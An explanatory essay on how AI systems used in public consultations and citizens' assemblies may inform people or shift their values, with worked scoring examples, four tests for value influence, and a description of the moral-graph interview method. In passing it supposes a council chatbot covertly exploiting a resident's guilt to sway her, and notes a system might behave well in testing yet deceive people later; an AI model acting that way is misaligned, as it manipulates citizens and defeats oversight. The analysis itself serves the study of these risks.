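# Informing Human Judgement or Shaping What People Value: AI in Public Deliberation and Governance

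## What AI does in public deliberation and what counts as a value

Public deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons before a collective decision and may change their minds. It happens at council hearings, in written consultations and in citizens' assemblies, where residents chosen by lot hear evidence, deliberate and recommend policy. Weinberg (2026) explains in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that, according to the theory of deliberative democracy, a collective decision gets its legitimacy from the quality of the reasoning that led to it, and adding up people's existing preferences is not enough.

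Deliberation is difficult in large groups. According to *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 participants. Open comment periods reach far more people but produce little exchange among them. Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read and write at that larger scale, and governments have begun to use them to do so. A system that explains a choice or summarizes what others think about it may leave people better informed, and may also change what they treat as important.

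Suppose a town council must decide whether to build homes on a park. It puts an AI system on its website to explain the plan, answer questions and help residents write comments. The system then condenses several thousand comments into a few pages for the councillors. One resident starts out wanting to keep the park but, after half an hour with the system, wants the homes. She may have learned something about the homes, or she may have come to care less about the park. Most people would say the system informed her in the first case and influenced her values in the second, but she gives the council the same answer in both.

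### What the systems do now

The OECD and a German foundation have jointly studied 50 cases of AI in citizen participation, from 22 countries. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026), the most widespread uses are making sense of large volumes of comments, answering questions as a virtual assistant, and translation. The town with the park might use AI for any of five jobs, and each has a real counterpart:

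- Briefing: chatbots in several of those 50 cases help citizens find information and ways to take part.
- Summarising: Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse over 4,000 long responses on a contested land-use issue, as Weinberg reports.
- Helping people write: the British service Objector drafts objections to planning applications for £45, according to eWeek's *How AI Is Fueling a New Wave of Nimbyism*.
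- Mediating: researchers ran a virtual citizens' assembly of UK residents with the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements a group might accept (The Living Library's *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* carries the abstract).
- Advising: planning officers from three English councils began testing a prototype in May 2026 that finds the policies and constraints bearing on an application, as MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) describes. MHCLG is the UK ministry responsible for housing and local government.

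Much of AI's appeal in public consultations is speed. PlanAI, a tool that the University of Liverpool built with the planning service for Greater Cambridge, summarised three consultations in 16 minutes, compared with 18.5 hours by hand. The software divides each submission into comments on policy areas, such as affordable housing or climate change, then summarises the comments on each area together. MHCLG's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026) gives those times but no comparable figure for accuracy, and planning officers in five more authorities were still checking whether the summaries captured what people had written. Greater Cambridge also lets respondents see an instant summary of their own comment and amend it before it goes to the councils. This protects the individual comment but does not determine how much space it gets once the software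 has merged it with thousands of others.

AI writing tools have changed the volume of public comments as well as their polish. RICS, the professional body for surveyors, dates Objector's launch to the end of 2025. Dan Peters, who covers local government, reports that one AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to a single planning application in Manchester. English councils have also complained about AI-written comments that cite policies and court cases that do not exist. In response, the Planning Advisory Service (PAS), which supports councils, wrote *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations*. In it, PAS asks the platforms to keep the wording of a policy, an interpretation of how it applies, and the user's own opinion visibly separate in any draft. This is an attempt to separate information from judgement, and taking it further requires some definitions.

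### Values, beliefs and attitudes

A value is something, such as fairness or security, that a person treats as important across many situations and uses to judge options. The resident in the example values affordable housing and green space. She held these values before anyone proposed building on the park, and she would also apply them in an argument about a bus depot or a school field.

Her values conflict over the park, so she cannot decide what to do from them alone. She also needs value weights, which are how much each value counts against the others in a particular judgement. Two neighbours can hold the same values and still vote differently because one gives affordability more weight.

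A belief is something a person takes to be true, including about what a policy would do. "These homes will bring rents down" is a belief, and evidence can show it to be wrong. An attitude is a stance for or against one policy or object, such as "I am against the homes," and it depends on both beliefs and values.

Most opinion research measures attitudes. Issues in Science and Technology's *What Do We Want From AI?* notes that polls usually ask citizens how far they agree with particular policy proposals, and argues that they could and should ask about public values too. In the park example, a poll on the proposal records the resident's change of mind but not its cause.

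### A weighted score for the park

Psychologists have a simple way to connect these terms. In expectancy-value theory, as AURA Lab's *Expectancy Value Theory* sets it out, a person's attitude towards something is a sum over the beliefs that are salient to that person. Each belief enters the sum as its strength multiplied by how good or bad the person finds the attribute it concerns. A small variation on that formula gives a score for each option:

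score = sum, over all considerations, of (value weight × expected effect)

Suppose the weights add up to 1, and each option gets a score on each consideration, from 0 if it does nothing for that consideration to 1 if it does as much as anyone could hope. The resident starts with a weight of 0.5 each for affordability and green space. She expects building to score 0.6 on affordability and, because the plan keeps a few trees, 0.1 on green space. She expects keeping the park to score 0.2 on affordability and 0.6 on green space.

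Building then scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. Keeping the park scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40, so she narrowly prefers to keep it.

Now the system tells her that the developer has signed a contract to let most of the homes below market rent, which she did not know. If the contract exists, this is plain information. Her estimate of what building would do for affordability rises from 0.6 to 0.8, which raises the score for building to 0.45, and she changes sides without any change in her weights.

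Suppose instead that she learns nothing new. The system talks with her at length, in a warm tone, about young families and housing costs, and by the end her weights have moved to 0.7 for affordability and 0.3 for green space. Building scores 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45, the same as after the news of the contract. The park falls to 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32. She again switches from the park to homes, and a poll would record the same change as before.

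The verdict can also change without a new fact or a new weight, because the theory sums only over salient beliefs. A consideration that nobody brings to mind drops out of the sum. If the system's briefing covers rents, waiting lists and building costs accurately but doesn't mention green space, the resident may judge on affordability alone. Building then scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and the park 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

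| What happened | Build homes | Keep the park | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.35 | 0.40 | the park |
| A new fact about rents | 0.45 | 0.40 | the homes |
| A shift in weights, no new fact | 0.45 | 0.32 | the homes |
| Green space left unmentioned | 0.30 | 0.10 | the homes |

Each of these changes could be smaller than in the example and still reverse her preference. With the other numbers held at their starting values, building overtakes the park once its expected effect on affordability passes 0.70, once the weight on affordability passes about 0.56, or once green space gets less than four-fifths of the attention she would normally give it. The starting margin was only 0.05, and on a question that divides a town, many residents will have margins about that small.

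Further questions can separate causes that a single poll cannot. A changed belief about this park and these homes should not affect her other judgements, whereas a lasting change in her weights will. Suppose the council also owns a disused depot, which could become flats (0.5 for affordability, nothing for green space) or a public garden (nothing for affordability, 0.6 for green space). At equal weights she prefers the garden, by 0.30 to 0.25. At weights of 0.7 for affordability and 0.3 for green space she prefers the flats, by 0.35 to 0.18. The resident who only learned about the contract still wants the garden. If the cause was omission, she should go back to wanting the park when reminded of the green space.

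Few real people have fixed weights like these, and some work out what matters to them only while they are arguing about it. A single sentence can also change both a belief and a weight. A resident who hears that 900 families are waiting for a home may both expect the building to do more good and decide that affordability matters more than she had thought. The arithmetic is still useful because it clarifies the claim that a system "only gave information". That claim would have to mean that the person's beliefs changed, that her weights changed only through her own reflection, and that nothing that mattered to her was left out.

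That last condition is the easiest to overlook, and it matters for tools already in use. The PAS guidelines tell AI platforms to leave property values out of planning comments because English planning decisions do not take them into account. A resident who is mainly worried about the price of her house will therefore get a draft that does not mention it. That limit comes from a rule anyone can read, but often no such rule exists. Weinberg imagines a transit plan that draws 10,000 comments, 200 of them about its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood, and a summary that folds those 200 into a general heading such as "community impact". Councillors who read the summary would judge the plan without that consideration, even though no one had decided to remove it. Weinberg argues that decisions about what counts as relevant information are passing to private vendors who have no democratic mandate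 to make them.

### Who supplies the weights

A common answer to all this is that a system may help people find means to their ends and see the consequences of their choices, but should not invent what to value. In terms of the score, the system may estimate effects and suggest options nobody had thought of, such as building homes on the depot instead of the park, but the people concerned must decide what gets a weight and how large each weight is.

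The rule extends a division of labour that is older than AI. Claudia Chwalisz gave the usual version in a speech reported in DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, saying that experts can say what is possible, but public deliberation is needed to say what is desirable. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Futarchy*, proposed a form of government based on the same division, with the slogan "vote values, but bet beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and speculators would bet on which policies would raise it. A policy would become law when market prices clearly indicated that it would raise welfare.

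In *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, the philosopher Thomas Christiano (2019) gives a reason for drawing the line there. In his account, citizens choose society's aims and the rest of the state works to realise them. Society generally recognises experts on rents or drainage, but not on what its aims should be. Some people may well think better about aims than others, but a diverse society has no uncontroversial way to identify them. In Christiano's account, citizens also choose the trade-offs between values, precisely enough to guide policy. Otherwise, a council could ask residents to name their values, hear "affordability and green space", and let the system decide about the park by picking weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

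Writers on AI have taken the same position. Enríquez and colleagues write that AI should "inform and enable choices, not make them". *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), on the use of AI by government agencies, argues that when a decision depends on a trade-off between values, AI should clarify what people are deciding and leave the decision to them. It warns of "values laundering", in which a choice between values passes for a neutral technical result. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) goes further, arguing that even an AI that chose correctly would bypass the deliberation through which a community decides what it cares about. MHCLG applies the same principle to its planning prototype, promising that the software will find policies, precedents and constraints and leave the "balancing of competing considerations" to the officer.

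How well the promise holds depends on where finding facts stops and balancing values starts, and Christiano's account shows why that is hard to settle. Citizens who choose aims also need some confidence that the state is pursuing them, so they need facts, and an AI briefing could supply those cheaply to people who have never had an adviser. But becoming informed can change people's preferences. Christiano counts this as something democrats expect and often hope for, so a resident whose priorities shifted during a good discussion has not necessarily been wronged. It also means there is no neutral measure of who is well informed, because which facts are worth knowing depends on what a person cares about. A two-page briefing on the park must leave out nearly all the facts about it. If it has a paragraph on rents and none on the bats in the old trees, someone, or some piece of software, has already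 judged what matters.

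## Four tests for telling information from influence over values

Any briefing already reflects someone's view of what matters, so a resident cannot tell whether a system has only informed her by checking that its sentences are true. Philosophers and AI researchers have looked for the line in four places, and each gives a test that someone could apply to the council's system:

- Content test: the system crosses the line when it makes value claims and not only factual ones.
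- Source test: it crosses the line when a value in the outcome came from the system and not from the people concerned.
- Process test: it crosses the line when it hides its influence or bypasses a person's own reasoning.
- Effect test: it crosses the line when people's values measurably move in a direction that the system caused.

These tests can produce opposite results for similar conversations. A chatbot that tells the resident she should care more about families on the waiting list fails the content test, though it hides nothing. One that gives her only true figures about rents makes no value claim, but it may still change her priorities more than the first.

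### Keeping to the facts

The idea behind the content test goes back to David Hume, who noticed in the eighteenth century that moral writers move without explanation from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be. No fact about rents implies by itself that a council ought to build homes. That conclusion also needs a premise about how much lower rents matter, and a system that passes the content test leaves residents to supply it.

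Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology, turned this into a working rule for scholars. In *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy*, Weber (1904) held that an empirical science cannot establish what anyone should do. But scholars can work out whether a means will achieve an end, what else it will cause, and which other values would suffer if the end were pursued. They can also check whether a person's aims are consistent and identify the standards behind them. By that rule, the council's system could show the resident that her wish to keep the whole park conflicts with her wish for lower rents, and estimate how much of one she would lose by pursuing the other. It could also point out that she argued the opposite way about a school field last year, but she would still have to decide what to give up.

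Weber's reasons concerned power as well as logic. In *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics* (1917), he complained about German professors who preached politics in lecture halls where nobody could contradict them, to students who had to attend for the sake of their careers. Professors who wanted to campaign could write for the newspapers or speak at public meetings, as any citizen could. A resident alone with the council's official chatbot is in a rather similar position to those students. She can argue back, but nobody from the other side is there to correct what she hears. Weber also found openly passionate lecturers easier to tolerate than cool ones, because an audience can hear the passion and allow for it. A chatbot typically uses the same even tone to report the number of homes and to say what compromise would be reasonable.

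Most sociologists now reject Weber's ideal of value neutrality. Hammersley (2017) thinks this is largely due to misconceptions, and defends Weber's position as mostly sound. A more damaging objection came from the philosophy of science, and it applies even to an AI system that never uses the word "ought".

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgments when they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want far more certainty that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Rudner did not rely on the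 familiar points that scientists choose their topics and have personal biases, since defenders of value-free science could reply that these come before the science or are faults in it.

Suppose the park lies beside a river, and the council's system has to decide whether to warn in its briefing that the new homes may flood. Its model gives a 10% chance of a serious flood within 30 years. If the system leaves out the warning and the flood comes, families who had no warning lose their belongings or worse. If it gives the warning and no flood comes, the council may have dropped homes that people needed. Call the harm of a missed flood M and the harm of a needless warning F. Giving the warning does less expected harm than leaving it out when

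probability of flood × M > (1 − probability of flood) × F

which is the same as

probability of flood > F / (F + M)

If a missed flood is 19 times as bad as a needless warning, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%, and the system should warn. If a missed flood is only 4 times as bad, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%, and the system should leave the warning out, even though the river and the forecast are the same. A river gauge can't measure how much worse a missed flood is than a needless warning. A programmer who sets the threshold at 5% because it is a familiar number has judged a missed flood to be 19 times as bad without noticing.

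One option is to print the 10% and let readers apply their own thresholds. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, proposed this for science in general. A scientist who certifies a batch of polio vaccine as safe cannot know whether a doctor will give it to a child or a vet will give it to a pet monkey. The same evidence might justify injecting the monkey but not the child, so no single verdict suits both users. The scientist should therefore report a probability and leave the decision to people who know what is at stake for them. In the park example, a couple hoping to buy one of the homes may find 10% alarming, while a family that has spent six years on the waiting list may accept it.

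Rudner had already argued that reporting a probability of 10% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 10%, and that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he counted the problem among several that might be fatal to his view. He also admitted that the scheme would be difficult in practice. A two-page briefing with a probability in every sentence would be nearly unreadable.

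Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, found a further difficulty in the work scientists do before they calculate a probability. Her examples are studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals. A stricter statistical standard produces fewer false alarms but more missed dangers, and only a better experiment reduces both. Similar risks arise when researchers choose a method, decide which data to trust and interpret the results. Suppose one old gauge by the park recorded a very high water level that may have been a flood or a broken sensor. The model gives a probability of 10% with that reading and 3% without it. A resident who acts on anything above 5% will act on the first figure but not the second, and she will not know that someone chose whether to include the reading. Douglas concludes that scientists cannot leave all the value judgements to users, because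 users do not see many of the decisions that require them.

Philosophers still disagree about this. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, maintains that Douglas has not refuted Jeffrey or Isaac Levi, who held that deciding how to act presupposes value judgements but deciding what to believe does not. Levi's distinction is a weaker defence for a public chatbot than for a scientist, because showing residents a warning is an action, whatever anyone believes about the river. The argument from inductive risk also applies to research about AI. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a contest in which models predicted people's life outcomes poorly. If officials wrongly conclude from it that such outcomes are unpredictable, social policy may be less effective and less consistent. If they wrongly conclude that outcomes are highly predictable, they may misspend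 public money and harm the people a policy should help.

The words in a briefing can also describe and evaluate at once. Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy*, discussed words such as "cruel", which philosophers call thick ethical concepts. A historian can use "cruel" to describe a king, and a parent can use it to condemn a teacher. R. M. Hare, who defended a division between facts and values, tried to split such words into a description and an attitude, so that "cruel" would mean roughly "causing deep suffering" plus disapproval. Putnam replied that the description doesn't fit. Surgeons caused terrible pain before anaesthetics without usually being cruel, and someone who deliberately ruins a young person's talent may be very cruel without causing any obvious pain. To apply the word well, a speaker must be able to imagine the point of view from which cruelty is bad.

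Planning is full of milder examples, such as "overcrowded", "neglected" and "out of character". A careful writer can replace some of them, for instance by giving the number of people per room instead of writing "overcrowded". Putnam's argument still allows for a large difference between "the site covers three hectares" and "the council must build", but it does mean that checking for forbidden words will not catch every value claim.

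Weber knew that a speaker could obey the rule and still defeat its purpose. He wrote that a lecturer can push a preference with special force by "letting the facts speak for themselves", which he considered the worst abuse. He admitted that facts and evaluations are difficult to separate, but thought scholars had a duty to try. Rudner started from the opposite position but reached a compatible conclusion, that scientists should be precise about the value judgements they make instead of making them unconsciously. For the council's system, that would mean publishing the 5% threshold and the reason for it, so that residents who disagree with the 19 can say so.

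### Tracing values back to people

A system could recommend building on the park and still be doing what residents want, provided the weights behind the recommendation are theirs. The source test therefore depends less on wording than on where each value came from. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, 2024), which discusses research at Google DeepMind, gives a reason for this test that does not depend on any weakness in AI. For something to be a human value, humans have to hold it. A system may know more about rents than any resident, and may even put residents' values into words better than they can. But if no resident would endorse a value under the best conditions for thinking it over, it is not one of theirs.

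Charlie Steiner, commenting on the post, doubted that people are such a reliable source. Their answers change with the framing and with what they have read, and they sometimes disagree with their own earlier answers. A sufficiently capable AI could also predict what a committee of humans would say about a proposal, so the committee would not need to meet. Bridgers and colleagues accepted that snap answers are unreliable and suggested improving them through deliberation, varied expertise and AI assistance. They also asked how anyone could check the AI's predictions without consulting people. Values also change, and a system that behaved well during testing might deceive people later.

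That answer is convincing about checking, but even a perfect forecast would bypass the residents' deliberation. Alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, cannot replace that deliberation either. Even if it succeeded completely, people would still have to decide what they value, and whether and when AI should take part in that process. If companies deploy systems early because they fear falling behind, they do so without anyone having decided whether or when AI should take part.

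Designers can build this concern into a system by treating AI as a mediator instead of an optimiser. An optimiser finds the best way to reach a stated objective, such as building the most homes for the money. That suits route planning or fraud detection, where people largely agree on the goal. A mediator, in this sense, lays out the disagreement, for example by showing how much green space certain residents would lose if the council put affordability first. It does not choose between these priorities and, unlike the Habermas Machine, it need not draft a statement for the group. But someone still has to choose which trade-offs to display and whose concerns count as a community's concerns, so a mediator can also reflect its designer's values.

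In an early experiment called "Democratic AI", Koster and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning, a method in which software adjusts its behaviour to earn a reward, to design a rule for redistributing money in an economic game with human players. The AI aimed to win a majority of the players' votes. On a simple reading of the source test, the system passes because those votes set its target, but it still left critics dissatisfied.

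Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, objected to calling this democratic. They wrote that democracy also involves political leadership, organised groups and argument, and that people's preferences may change while they argue. An algorithm that adds up existing preferences arguably leaves no room for that. They called the research potentially important, but feared that widespread use of such methods would strengthen the companies that own the data, computing power and expertise, until "oligarchic" described the system better than "democratic". Their objection shows that "the value came from people" is incomplete until someone specifies which people, and whether they had a chance to think first, but it does not show that the redistribution rule was a bad one.

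John Dewey, the American pragmatist, held that people revise their ends as they examine the means. Suppose the resident wants the park left as it is. The system tells her that the council can pay for the park's upkeep only by closing the library, and she realises that she really wants somewhere free to take her children. She did not name that value at the start, and she would not have reached it that afternoon without the system. Weber's list of what scholars may do already includes this kind of help, because learning what an end would require them to give up can lead people to drop it.

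A defender of the source test can reply that a value need not exist before the conversation, as long as the person recognises it as her own and could have rejected it. Bridgers and colleagues describe a procedure of this kind for writing an AI's constitution, the set of principles it should follow. People deliberate about a series of questions, and the AI drafts a constitution from their answers. They criticise the draft, the AI revises it or points out contradictions in their criticism, and they reconsider. Enríquez and colleagues are more cautious about letting AI write the result, and prefer systems that find agreement among positions people have already stated. They argue that systems that generate a consensus statement risk replacing the deliberation. In either design, a person's approval means little if the system got it by wearing her down or hiding the alternatives, so the source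 test also needs a view about which ways of changing someone's mind are fair.

### Influence that people can see and resist

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), they aim to distinguish it from persuasion and coercion. Suppose the council's system infers from the resident's questions that she feels guilty about her adult son, who cannot afford to move out. Whenever she hesitates, it mentions young people living with their parents. Every sentence may be true, and she may never notice the pattern. If the system had told her it was about to give the best case for the homes, she could have been on her guard or asked for the other side. Susser and colleagues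 recognise that manipulation can cost people money, but they consider the loss of autonomy the deeper harm.

Nora Ammann approaches the same problem by asking when a change in values is legitimate. *Premise one* (Ammann, 2023), the first in a series of essays on the subject, argues that values are malleable. The next essay compares people who come to love jazz. One suspects that he is missing something, goes to concerts for weeks and gradually learns to hear it. Another joins a jazz cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Both end up with the same harmless taste, so the taste cannot explain why only the second case is troubling. Ammann suggests that the difference is self-determination, meaning how far the person directed the change and whether they could have slowed, stopped or reversed it.

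A third person comes to love jazz because a recommendation algorithm keeps suggesting jazz videos. Nobody coerced this person, but they didn't choose the process either, and the company designed the algorithm partly to hold attention. Ammann considers the case ambiguous. Many conversations with a council chatbot would be ambiguous in the same way, since the resident came to ask about bin collections or building heights, not to reconsider her values.

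Enríquez and colleagues say that AI in public deliberation should improve how citizens reason without influencing what they conclude. They derive this from four principles: preserve people's agency, encourage mutual respect, promote equality, and support active citizens without replacing them. They leave transparency off the list of basic principles because a system could fully disclose how it works and still manipulate people.

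Two experiments that they review test the distinction between influencing how people reason and influencing what they conclude. In the first, an AI suggested politer rephrasings to people arguing about politics. The conversations improved, but attitudes to policy did not shift. In the second, an AI asked people to set out the arguments for their own position and added no outside information. Their positions became less extreme, and they felt as much in control as people in the other conditions. Here the AI influenced people's conclusions by changing how they reasoned. Better reasoning often changes conclusions, so a strict ban on influencing them would rule out some of the best help an AI can give.

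People are also poor at noticing influence. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments with chatbots that had equal biases in opposite directions. Participants saw the chatbot that agreed with them as unbiased and the one that disagreed as biased. Asking residents whether they felt manipulated would therefore miss manipulation by a system that agrees with them. Not everyone agrees that manipulation has to be hidden. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, describes it as "sometimes hidden, always careless". On a view like that, a system could manipulate people openly by using whatever points persuade them, regardless of whether those points are good reasons.

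Even a careful and open system raises a problem of scale. Suppose 20,000 residents take advice about the park from 100 independent advisers, with 200 residents each. Every adviser argues honestly, but their choice of emphasis shifts support among their listeners by 2 percentage points, towards either the homes or the park. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel out, leaving a typical net shift of 2 divided by the square root of 100, or 0.2 points, which is about 40 people. If all 20,000 consult one system with an emphasis of the same strength, 400 people move in the same direction. On a close vote, whoever sets that emphasis may decide the result, even though nobody has lied to the residents or bypassed their reasoning.

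Residents may not notice the common source, either. Enríquez and colleagues describe correlation neglect, the tendency to treat related sources of information as if they were independent. Someone who hears the same argument from five neighbours may count it five times, although all five got it from the chatbot. A defender of the process test could say that the problem is monopoly, which calls for several competing systems and not a ban on good arguments. Weber similarly demanded that universities give every party a spokesman on the platform if professors may preach their values there. But several systems will help less if their developers trained them on much the same text in much the same way. A process test that examines one conversation at a time will miss both the common source and the similarities between systems.

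### Measuring whether values moved

An effect test avoids many of these difficulties because it requires no theory of thick concepts and no access to the designer's intentions. A researcher measures how much weight people give to different values, lets some of them use the system, and measures the weights again. If affordability has gained weight among users but not among similar non-users, the system caused the change. The test would also detect the influence of the single, honest adviser with 20,000 listeners, as long as its emphasis changed people's values as well as their beliefs.

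But deliberation is supposed to change people's preferences, and Enríquez and colleagues present this as part of its democratic value. According to the research they review, participants in deliberative forums learn more about the issues, recognise concerns they had not considered, adopt more moderate positions and become more willing to accept decisions they did not want. If any change in values counted against a process, a well-run citizens' assembly would score worse than a discussion that had no effect on its participants.

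The test can also miss influence that keeps values from changing. In a later essay, Ammann describes what happens when institutions turn values into explicit measures. Students and teachers concentrate on grades, and may stop noticing qualities that grades do not record, such as curiosity or wisdom. Ammann calls this "value collapse", a term from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, and expects AI systems that optimise for such measures to make it worse. Suppose the council asks residents to rate affordability and green space from 1 to 5, and its system then tailors every answer to those two ratings. A resident who might have discovered how much she values quiet, or living near her sister, never gets the chance. Her ratings are the same a year later, so a researcher would record no effect.

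One response is to compare the AI with good deliberation instead of with no change. Suppose residents give affordability an average weight of 0.50 before discussing the park. After an assembly with human facilitators the average is 0.54, and after an otherwise identical assembly with an AI system it is 0.58. The AI made a difference of 0.04. Human facilitators have their own emphases, so this does not measure how far the AI is from neutral, but it gives the council something specific to investigate. A researcher could also run two versions of the system, one that opens with housing and one that opens with the park. If residents' weights depend on which version they happened to get, their own reflection is not a good explanation for the change.

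Neither comparison can show whether a change was for the better. That is hard to settle because, as Ammann points out, a change in values also changes the standards by which a person would judge it. The resident may regret the coming change while she is at 0.50 but be glad of it once she is at 0.58. Judging the process avoids this problem, but Ammann accepts that someone who insists on legitimate change would have to refuse to press a button that magically made everyone peaceful, because nobody would have had a chance to back out.

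### What an observer would need to see

The four tests call for different evidence, and most of it is not in the text on a resident's screen.

| Test | What to observe | Who can provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The system's answers, its thresholds for reporting a risk, the data it discarded and the topics it left out | Users have the answers; the operator has the rest |
| Source | A trail from each value and weight in the result to something a participant said, and that person's agreement that it is right | The organiser and the participants |
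| Process | The system's instructions, what it infers about each user, how its answers differ between users, and how many people rely on it | Mainly the operator |
| Effect | Value weights before, straight after and some weeks later, among users and a randomly chosen comparison group | A researcher who can decide who gets the system |

For the content test, an auditor should not only read a sample of answers but also change one input at a time. Raising the flood forecast from 4% to 6%, for example, would reveal a hidden threshold at 5%. For the source test, the council could take each sentence of a summary that ranks one concern above another and check which comments support the ranking. If nobody made the comparison, the ranking came from the system. For the process test, an auditor could pose as several residents who ask the same question but have different worries, and check whether the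 system chooses facts that meet each resident's needs or uses each resident's weak points to apply pressure.

The effect test needs the most people. Researchers often express a change as a standardised effect, d, which is the change divided by the ordinary spread of answers. If residents' weights on affordability typically differ from the average by 0.20, a shift of 0.06 gives a d of 0.3. That shift is enough to change the vote of the resident who started at 0.50. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs 16 divided by d squared people, or about 178 here. Detecting a shift half as large would take about 711 people in each group, more than most citizens' assemblies could supply.

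The rule of thumb contains a value judgement. Researchers who follow it accept a false alarm in one trial out of 20 when the system has no effect, and a missed shift in one trial out of five when there is a real shift of the chosen size. They therefore tolerate a higher risk of overlooking a system that changes people's values than of wrongly finding that a system does so. Rudner's argument implies that this choice should depend on which mistake would be worse for the town.

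## An AI that interviews people about their values: the moral graph

The source test requires each value in a result to be traceable to something a participant said. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes a method meant to make this possible. A chatbot interviews people about a hard question and writes down what matters to each of them, and the participants then judge which of the written values are wiser. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group, developed the method, and OpenAI funded the first trial. The group wanted values that a company could use to train a model such as ChatGPT, but a council could interview residents about a park in the same way.

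### From an interview to a card

Each interview starts with a question a user might ask ChatGPT, such as what to do about a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework. The participant says what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. Many people begin with a rule or a slogan. The chatbot, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, then tries to find out why they hold it. It may ask what good thing the rule protects, when the person last faced a similar choice, or what someone they admire would pay attention to.

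These questions rest on the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend wants it to be open and to suit an intimate conversation. The wish for intimacy is recorded as a value because it shows what the person cherishes, while the opening hours are left out because they are only a means.

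The chatbot turns the answers into a values card, which has a title, a short summary and a list of what the person pays attention to when making choices based on that value. A card is more specific than a broad value such as fairness or security. Three people who value honesty might get three different cards, one about matching claims to the evidence, one about avoiding misunderstandings and one about speaking in a way that feels true to oneself. Participants can ask for changes until they are satisfied, and 97% of those in the trial ended up with a card.

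Before showing a participant a new card, the software looks for a similar one from an earlier participant's interview. If a language model judges that the two cards express the same value, the participant sees the earlier card instead and says how well it fits.

### From cards to a graph

GPT-4 then writes short stories about fictional people who used to base their choices on one card and now base them on another. Each participant reads three of these stories and says whether the person in each became wiser. Here, "wiser" means that the new value makes the old one unnecessary, because it clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it with other concerns.

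If most voters say yes, the software draws an arrow from the old card to the new one and labels it with a context, such as "when advising someone in distress". It draws no arrow if a substantial minority thinks the change goes the wrong way, or if the answers are widely scattered. The cards and arrows make up the moral graph. Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, to find the leading values. A card scores well if arrows lead to it from other cards that score well.

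Suppose interviews about the park produce three cards. Quick Relief attends to how soon families on the waiting list can move in. Lasting Homes attends to whether they could still afford the rent in ten years. Rooted Neighbours attends to whether people can stay in the town and have somewhere green to meet. Twenty residents judge each story:

| Change in the story | Wiser | Not wiser | Not sure | Arrow |
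|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick Relief to Lasting Homes | 16 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| Lasting Homes to Rooted Neighbours | 13 | 2 | 5 | yes |
| Rooted Neighbours to Quick Relief | 9 | 8 | 3 | no |

When no card has more than one arrow leaving it, a common version of PageRank is

score = 0.15 + 0.85 × (sum of the scores of the cards whose arrows lead here)

Quick Relief has no incoming arrows and scores 0.15. Lasting Homes scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.28, and Rooted Neighbours scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.28 = 0.39. Rooted Neighbours wins, although Lasting Homes received more votes, because its score includes the support that Lasting Homes gained from Quick Relief. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know and following the referrals.

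The result can depend on very few people. If three of the 13 who approved of the change to Rooted Neighbours had been unsure, there would have been no majority and therefore no arrow. Lasting Homes would have won, and the leading value would no longer have mentioned green space. GPT-4 writes the stories, and a slightly less moving one might be enough to produce that change.

### The trial with 500 Americans

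The 2023 trial involved 500 people who matched the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. They could choose the homework question, a question from a Christian girl considering an abortion, or a request to describe the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Half finished within 15 minutes. The trial produced a graph with 85 cards and 100 arrows.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* (2023), the first account of the trial, reports that Republicans and Democrats with different cards often agreed that a third card was wiser than either. Some evidence also suggests that the graph can pick out relevant experience. In 60 conversations, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and the card they most often produced was Informed Autonomy. As more votes came in, that card rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a count of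 direct votes. This evidence covers one card on one question, and the card came from only about 13 conversations.

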